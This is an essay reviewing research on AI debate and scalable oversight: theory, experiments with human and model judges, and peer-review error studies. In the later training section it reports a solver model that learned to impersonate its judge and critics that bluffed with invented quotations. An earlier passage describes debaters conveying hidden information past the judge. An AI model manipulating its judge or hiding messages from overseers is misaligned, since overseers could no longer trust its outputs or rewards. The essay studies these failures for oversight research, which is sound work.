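The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. The judge checked four small additions and one number, without having to count the primes. For numbers up to a trillion, 40 splits are enough.

Debates in ordinary language can work similarly. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and then prefers Alaska until Bob mentions a two-week express passport service. A judge who stopped too early could choose wrongly, so the debate continues until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

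"AI Safety via Debate" proved that optimal debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, or DEBATE = PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result relativises, meaning that it still holds when the debaters and judge can all consult the same oracle. Every statement in a debate is about an actual number, clause or plan, so the judge can consult a person about it. Nobody has to evaluate a logical formula at values such as 5 and 7, as the proof of IP = PSPACE requires.

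The proof follows the pattern of "there is" and "for all". The claim "there is an objective that has no exploits" takes two moves. Alice names an objective, Bob names an outcome that he says is an exploit, and the judge looks at the outcome. Alice wins if she names an objective for which every reply by Bob fails. With more moves, Alice can defend the outcome and Bob can answer her defence.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge rules correctly on the debate's final statement. The last assumption is demanding, because a dishonest debater will steer the debate towards any statement the judge gets wrong. Irving and colleagues rest the whole approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

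In theory, the judge needs very little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In its main technique, cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, Alice's result for it and its two inputs, and has to get only that step right. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of s steps, or about 33 bits for a billion steps, though Bob has to find the wrong step among the billion. The paper also proves that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

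Debaters also need to be free to make claims that summarise a lot of detail. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which the debaters can only reveal single facts, and the judge will hear at most N facts from each side. Debate leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N facts, but it can go badly wrong if the answer depends on more. For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of 40 switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, a judge who has seen 38 of them knows no more about the answer than at the start. Debaters who could state subtotals, as Alice did with the primes, would avoid this problem.

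### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he always knew which half contained the lie. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that honest debaters often don't know where the mistake is. They tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

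They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime but that nobody has publicly factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which, because doing so reliably would mean being able to factor the number. When the honest debater gives a valid proof that the number is not prime, the dishonest one responds the same way, saying that some step must be wrong but that it is hard to say which.

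Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following the proof, so it means little that nobody has found the factor. But they found no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step.

The dishonest arguments were easy to produce. The debater picks and argues for a series of supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten rounds, a wrong answer rests on about five false claims, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false. Random checks are nearly useless when the argument is longer and has fewer mistakes. If a 1,000-step argument has a single mistake, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

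The original theorem does not account for this because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, a large step down from PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins.

They also saw a more ordinary version of the problem. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience, but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system that has learned good instincts from data would be in the same position.

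### Debaters with limited time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument step by step, so that Bob can find any mistake by reading it through. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T·log T steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The method requires that a person could judge every step and that the judge rules correctly on the disputed one.

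This requires Alice to have such an argument and the time to write it. If she has written a large program, she must document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. An AI system that reached its answer without explicit reasoning may have no such argument.

The 2023 paper also covers judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question. Alice then states the probability of each answer, and Bob can challenge a probability that is too far off. The theorem assumes that small errors in these probabilities cause an error in the conclusion at most K times as large, where K is a constant. The number of questions still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be enormous. In the version of the protocol printed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a judge would have to give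 more than 19 million independent answers to settle one challenge when K = 1. Researchers rarely try to make such numbers small when they only need a proof, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to keep the short arguments without the hidden flaws. Alice again splits her claim into smaller claims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to say which is false. Alice must then pick one and say whether his number is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins.

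In the factoring example, Bob could give a low probability to both "no factor below X" and "no factor above X". Alice would then need to show that one of these probabilities was too low, which she can't do because she knows no more about the factors than he does. More generally, the paper proves that Bob can always choose probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

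This makes things harder for an honest Alice, because her argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. Suppose she has a correct proof that depends on all of its 1,000 steps. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct and treats the steps as independent, he gives the whole proof about a 37% chance, and Alice may be unable to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. She will lose unless she can find a stable argument for the same conclusion.

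So the protocol is meant to fail by rejecting good arguments rather than by accepting bad ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the same point, but adds that the protocol won't be very useful if many of the questions people care about lack stable arguments. The sketch also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. UK AISI lists further open problems: an honest Alice needs accurate probabilities of her own to know which of Bob's to challenge, and the protocol no longer has a place for counterarguments.

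The main theorem in an earlier version of the 2025 paper was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. The 2023 result about inconsistent judges is less likely to contain such an error, because its authors also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of questions. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or chooses one of her smaller claims to debate further.

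Suppose Alice says a method is sound because most of the 99 papers on it support it. If she says 66 papers support it but at most 49 do, then at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about one chance in four of catching a false claim by checking one at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten. If she says exactly 50 papers support it, a single false claim is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors. With this objection allowed, honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

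The number of repetitions needed grows quickly with the number of levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of catching a lie at each of five levels, his overall chance is one in 1,024, so the debaters have to repeat the protocol thousands of times. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims that five levels of 99 would produce. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so researchers who want a substantially better one will have to assume something about how people judge.

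### One prover and no opponent

Debate needs an opponent that tries to win, is about as capable as the proposer, and argues for the truth when the proposer lies. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having such an opponent. People need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any of their systems.

The theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out a one-prover protocol that works for every question. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the questions. They call a computation *robust* if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change its result. Suppose that a conclusion rests on 100,000 human judgements and would stay the same if 1% of them were wrong. The prover predicts all the judgements and proves that the conclusion follows from its predictions. If the conclusion is false, more than 1,000 of the predictions must be wrong, and a judge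 who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The judge has to be right about the sampled questions.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway, and that taking the majority answer from several people can provide it. This works for conclusions that depend on the general weight of the evidence. But the claim "this plan contains no fatal flaw" is hardly robust at all, because one changed answer reverses it. Asking five people about each of the contract's 10,000 clauses doesn't help much, because a lying prover could change the majority on a clause by misreporting only three of the 50,000 answers. Checking claims like this still requires someone to look for the flaw.

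Chen and colleagues' other protocol needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that this is possible for human judgement.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the robust case cheaper by using something that is possible with AI systems and not with human witnesses. The verifier saves a copy of the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together. (Barnes and Christiano had used saved copies of debaters in a similar way, to stop them from changing what an ambiguous statement meant.)

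Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that consult a simple program for recognising handwritten digits. The verifier consulted this program about 76 times, even when the full computation would have consulted it 67 million times, and a false result had less than one chance in a trillion of being accepted. The protocol needs no cryptographic assumptions, which Guan and colleagues see as an advantage because AI is subjecting them to increasing scrutiny. But the guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a file on another computer.

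*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a protocol that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. People cryptographically sign each of their judgements, and the prover shows that its conclusion follows from signed judgements. A verifier can check this quickly and only has to trust the signers. The prover can't forge or predict signatures, so somebody has to make every judgement. The protocol is useful when many parties want to check the same result, but it doesn't reduce the work of judging.

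### Correct verdicts and learned systems

Even if the judge always picks the right winner, a debater can usually choose among many true statements that would win, and Holland and colleagues point out that it can make this choice for its own purposes. In their model, a debater can win while also conveying information unrelated to the debate, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for small biases that persist from round to round, which reduces the effect but gives the judge more work. People who read AI debates would therefore need to watch what else they come to believe, as well as whether the verdict is right.

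Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to the framework of complexity classes. These classes describe the hardest instances of a problem, which Lechner and colleagues think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve. If a system seems to solve a hard problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. Its advantage over people would then lie mostly in what it has learned, which theorems about computing power don't describe well.

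They also point out that debate is meant for training systems. A theorem may show that honest debaters have a winning strategy, but training might not find it. Lechner and colleagues model training as a series of questions over which the debaters learn what convinces the judge. In some cases, competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

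The theorems still hold despite this objection, because a guarantee against every possible liar also covers one that learned to lie from data. But the objection weakens the inference from "debate can settle any question in PSPACE" to "people can use debate to train a system that knows more than they do".

The result about the judge's mistakes is the most worrying one for practice. In ordinary machine learning of this kind, a system that receives k wrong labels can keep its own mistakes close to k, apart from terms that matter less as k grows. But in learning from debate, for any number d, there are problems on which k wrong verdicts force the learner to make mistakes in proportion to d times k. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore train a system that is wrong far more often.

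## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

The debate theorems assume that the judge rules correctly on the small question left at the end. Experiments can test how often real judges do. To score the judge, experimenters need to know the right answer, but the judge must not be able to find it easily. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike calls this "the whole problem", because a realistic task that people can't evaluate directly usually has no answer key. Researchers work around this problem by hiding a text from the judge, planting flaws in good work, or choosing problems whose answers a computer can check.

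An experiment in which the judge examines an answer alone measures how well the judge can find flaws unaided. If the judge also hears an objection, the experiment may measure how well the judge recognizes a flaw once it is pointed out, but the result also depends on the objector. When the judge gets it wrong, the objector may have missed the flaw, or the judge may have failed to grasp the objection. Most studies report a single accuracy figure that mixes these failures.

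### Two debaters or one adviser

Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight". In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. The model was free to give its own answers, whereas in later, harsher experiments the experimenters make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

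In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. They saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. They could stop whenever they liked, and sessions averaged about 1,000 words. In the main experiment, the debaters and advisers were people too, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser. When the adviser defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time.

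The researchers then reviewed the human debates in which the judge had chosen wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. Some debates had both faults. Debates in which the judge missed a clear argument made up about 6% of all the human debates. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often people miss a clear point made to them, though it comes from short arguments about short stories.

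When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who chose correctly 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, more often than when it defended the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and made the AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most convincing one. The judges read at most 900 words per question. Human judges were 88% accurate after a debate, ten points higher than with the single adviser. This was close to the 89% or more that Khan and colleagues expected from people who could read the story.

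Much of this success came from the certified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, model judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges who saw only the quotations, without the arguments, were considerably more accurate than those who saw both. A certified quotation works much like a witness for a question in NP, and debate did well here partly because it gave such evidence to a judge who had none.

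*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Every question had two possible answers. Some tasks hid an article from the judge, while in others the judge could see everything that the debaters saw. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of task. But when nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they were allowed to read it themselves.

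Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser arguing for a random answer is a weak baseline for debate. They also tested advisers that each defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found these advisers equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. That trade-off is usually worth accepting in the show-and-judge test, because rejecting a good outcome does less harm than accepting an exploit.

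### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a topic about which the judges already had views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The 68 participants, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. They spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question the AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy by seven points, while a single adviser lowered it slightly.

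A wrong adviser did more damage than the average for the single adviser shows. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. Judges ended with the right answer in only 49% of these sessions. Over all 230 sessions with a wrong adviser, the share of judges who held the wrong answer rose from 39% to about 63%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which examines simple ways to help people who rely on one AI adviser, concludes from Khan and colleagues' results that judges agree more with stronger advisers and so become less accurate.

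The newest study of this kind used the strongest debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge read one debate, in which each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

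| Study | Judges and task | Without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, hidden story, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People, hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models, hidden story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People, COVID-19 claims | 61% before advice, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
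| Carro and colleagues | People, science and technology | 51% before advice, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues' debate group improved by 16 points, but it had only about 90 people and happened to start well below the group with a single adviser, so some of the gain may be luck. Even if the whole gain is real, judges who had just read a strong model's case for the truth still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. These debaters had no hidden text to draw certified quotations from, so the judges mostly had to weigh one confident assertion against another.

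When Carro and colleagues combined several human judges' post-debate answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question with one another did not improve accuracy further.

A judge who can send back unclear work also needs to know when to doubt their own judgment. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were at least 75% confident after a debate on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' study, only 28% of judgments reached 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were wrong. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of the human debates in which they were at least 95% confident. Sending back doubtful cases reduces errors, but the remaining error rates are far too high to support the no-miss claim.

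### Language models as judges

People's time is scarce, so developers would like models to do much of the judging, but experiments with model judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate after a debate than the human judges were (78.5% against 70.1%).

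Carro and colleagues had a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected itself only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed with a panel of different models. Copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so adding more copies gives little protection against those mistakes.

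In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had one model question another about its answers to very hard exam questions. In two tests, they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. In ordinary use, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

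### Critics that point out flaws

The show-and-judge test gives the judge a complete outcome to assess. In the closest experiments, the judge can see the whole answer and a critic comments on it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and 976 programming problems. A strong model produced an answer and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the strong model, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Nobody told either copy to defend something it considered false.

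In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones barely changed. In these pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's score. This suggests that the judges could recognise nearly everything the critic found and were limited by the critic's ability to find flaws.

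In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and so made no difference to the results. Having a critic also led the judges to do less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues found that, among one judge's correct verdicts, it had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic said without examining it.

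In an earlier study with human judges, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people AI-written criticisms of summaries. Leike, who worked on the study, reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people found 50% more flaws with this help than without it. He found the effect surprisingly large because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He suggests that the people may not have been very careful to begin with, which could explain the result.

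AI systems wrote some of the summaries in this experiment and people wrote the others, including some with a deliberate flaw. The criticisms helped with all of them. But people tend to plant flaws that are easy to find, as Leike conceded when an audience member asked. An increase of 50% also doesn't show how many flaws were missed. If people find 20 of 100 flaws alone and 30 with help, they have found 50% more and still missed 70.

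A critic model may also detect flaws that it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could state what was wrong with the bad ones. A large gap would mean that the model's critiques leave out much of what it can detect. Leike reports that the gap was surprisingly small and that his team later struggled to produce a clear example of it, even on a set of programs made for the purpose. However, the gap did not shrink as the models grew, which is worrying for the show-and-judge test because it depends on large models reporting everything they detect.

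Elasky and colleagues summarise two other findings. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critics help people find bugs in AI-written code but sometimes invent problems. Someone then has to check the criticism, which is easy for a claim like "this input makes the program crash" and harder for a claim like "this design will cause trouble later".

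Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each person saw only one step of an argument, as the judge does in much of debate theory, and said whether it was valid. People caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on the same sort of step varied widely and the combined result was unreliable, which suggests that even a small step can be hard to judge without seeing the surrounding argument.

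### Whether models check better than they solve

Elasky and colleagues also compared solving problems with judging answers. Their strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged whether an answer was correct. Accuracy was higher for judging in every pair, for both the programs and the puzzles.

This supports the slogan less than it seems to, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems and then judges its own answers. If it approves every answer without checking, its judgments are right 70% of the time. If it can spot some of its mistakes without rejecting too many correct answers, its judging accuracy will be higher than 70%. The gap shows that checking adds some information, but not that checking is easy, and the size of the gap did not predict which judges benefited from a critic.

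Mathematics problems with short final answers are harder to check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked judges to decide only whether the final number was correct. An error in the working doesn't prove that the number is wrong, since a bad argument can end in the right answer. A judge who spots an error may therefore have to solve the problem from scratch. This fits the exception that Leike, Krueger and colleagues made in 2018 for tasks with few possible outcomes.

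Khan and colleagues got more persuasive arguments by generating many drafts and picking the best than by having a model criticise a draft and rewrite it. They took this as a sign that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

### Training a system on the judge's approval

In most of these experiments, the researchers told a model to be persuasive but did not train it to be. Training is a more demanding test of the judge, because a system rewarded whenever the judge approves can make many thousands of attempts and will tend to repeat whatever worked, including anything that worked only because of a weakness in the judge.

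Khan and colleagues approximated this by selecting increasingly persuasive arguments. Model judges became less accurate as single advisers grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because selection improved the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging its answers. The judge stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The trained model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising.

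The solver had learned to manipulate the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. By the time training was 30% complete, it was impersonating the judge in about 90% of its answers. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver learned to do this without being told to deceive anyone, because it was trained to win the approval of a fallible judge.

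Adding a critic held this off. The same model learned to play both roles, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

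The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by requiring criticisms to be 50 to 150 words long, but they think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training without such limits. A short limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle flaw properly. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, solvers became more accurate while critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

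Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution, claiming that the solver had misread the question, and using capital letters for emphasis. This easily swayed the judge, but letting the solver reply repaired much of the damage. Replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their critics were not trained to win. Those critics mostly erred by approving bad answers and rarely invented objections, so a reply had little to correct.

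One of their smaller experiments bears directly on whether a judge can recognize the truth once shown it. The researchers trained a critic with access to the correct answers and rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned only slowly to convince the judge, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained just to do that. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. Either way, a system could correctly identify a wrong solution, say so, and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

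The judges here were models, and people may have different weaknesses. The best-known study with people is Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Kenton and colleagues cite as showing that training on human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but factually wrong. Training can also make answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, trained models to produce solutions that a small model could check, and the solutions also became easier for people to check in limited time.

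### What happens as the gap grows

The case for using these methods on superhuman systems depends on how accuracy changes as the gap in ability between system and judge grows. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in four games: debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a search for backdoors in computer code, and a war game. They measured strength with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess; a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given rating gap, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

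Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters help the judge, which seems to contradict this, but both debaters in their experiment improved together, so the judge also gained a better advocate for the truth. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that the same effect was small across a wider range of tasks. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people as debaters and advisers, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debate but fell from 80% to 74% with a single adviser.

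Weak judges may also be unable to use good help. The weakest judge in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. The smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' study gained nothing from a critic. These results, along with the collapse of Gemma-3-4B in Carro and colleagues' experiments, suggest that a judge needs a certain level of competence before a debate helps. Nobody has measured that level for people judging arguments about, for example, the design of a new AI system.

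None of these systems surpassed its judge by as much as a superhuman system would. In the story experiments, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. The mathematics solver in the 2026 study started slightly below its judge, which could solve about 66% of the problems, and ended at about 75%. The widest measured gap was in Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A critic still raised that judge's score by 14 points. This is encouraging, but errors in these puzzles are easy to show, because the answer is a small coloured grid and a critic can point to the square that breaks the pattern.

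Most of the other tasks had two possible answers or a final answer that a computer could check, because the experimenters needed an answer key. A plan for a company, or a proposed method for aligning the next generation of AI, has no such key and can be wrong in many ways at once.

The dishonest debaters may also have been weaker than future ones. Most were models that developers had trained to be honest and researchers then asked to defend something false. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instead told their solver to give wrong answers and then trained it as before. The training soon overrode the instruction, though they call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to later work. Michael and colleagues raise the same doubt about their human debaters, who may have missed dishonest strategies that would beat any honest opponent.

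## Studies of people checking papers, programs and appliances

Both sides of the dispute over verification appeal to people's experience of checking each other's work. In a comment on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth's post about programs that halt, Paul Christiano argued that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday life rather than from P and NP. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and a customer can tell that software is useful without being able to write it.

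Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He thought almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". So Wentworth was attacking the claim that reviewers can catch every problem, which Christiano wasn't defending. Neither of them gave figures for how much reviewers miss, though such figures exist.

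### Errors planted in papers

Researchers usually test reviewers by putting errors into a paper on purpose, sending it to them and counting how many they report. William Baxt and colleagues, in *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), invented an entire paper about a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. About 200 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* assessed it. They missed two thirds of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

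In the same year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. Some reviewers had to sign their reports, and some did not know who had written the paper, but neither condition changed the number of weaknesses they found.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference.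 A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the *BMJ* reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper and found almost a third of the errors. The research took months, so this result is consistent with the claim that checking is easier than producing, but it contradicts the claim that checkers miss nothing.

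These averages understate how well reviewers reject bad papers, because one serious error is enough to reject a paper. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others. The reviewer then has about a 95% chance of noticing at least one error in a paper that contains nine, but only a 29% chance in a paper that contains one. Reviewers can therefore be quite good at stopping careless work but bad at stopping a polished paper with a single fatal flaw, which is what a capable proposer that wanted approval would submit.

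On the same assumptions, four reviewers would all miss a single error about 25% of the time, and it would take 14 to bring that below 1%. But the calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of one another, which Schroter and colleagues' results make doubtful. In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation (a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments) more often than any other error, and they were particularly bad at noticing errors about the context of the study, so extra reviewers would mostly find the biased randomisation again.

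### Two committees for the same paper

Jan Leike takes a more hopeful view of peer review in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes four people three hours each, or 12 hours in total. Yet two independent committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Leike considers this very high for so little effort, and compares it with the 70–80% agreement among people who rated AI answers for OpenAI.

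The 77% comes from Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. As the conference's programme chairs, they chose 10% of the submissions at random and gave each to two committees, without telling either committee about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%.

Much of the agreement between the committees would have happened by chance. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees that accepted that share at random would disagree on 35.1% of the papers and agree on about 65%. Reading the papers raised agreement by 12 percentage points. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

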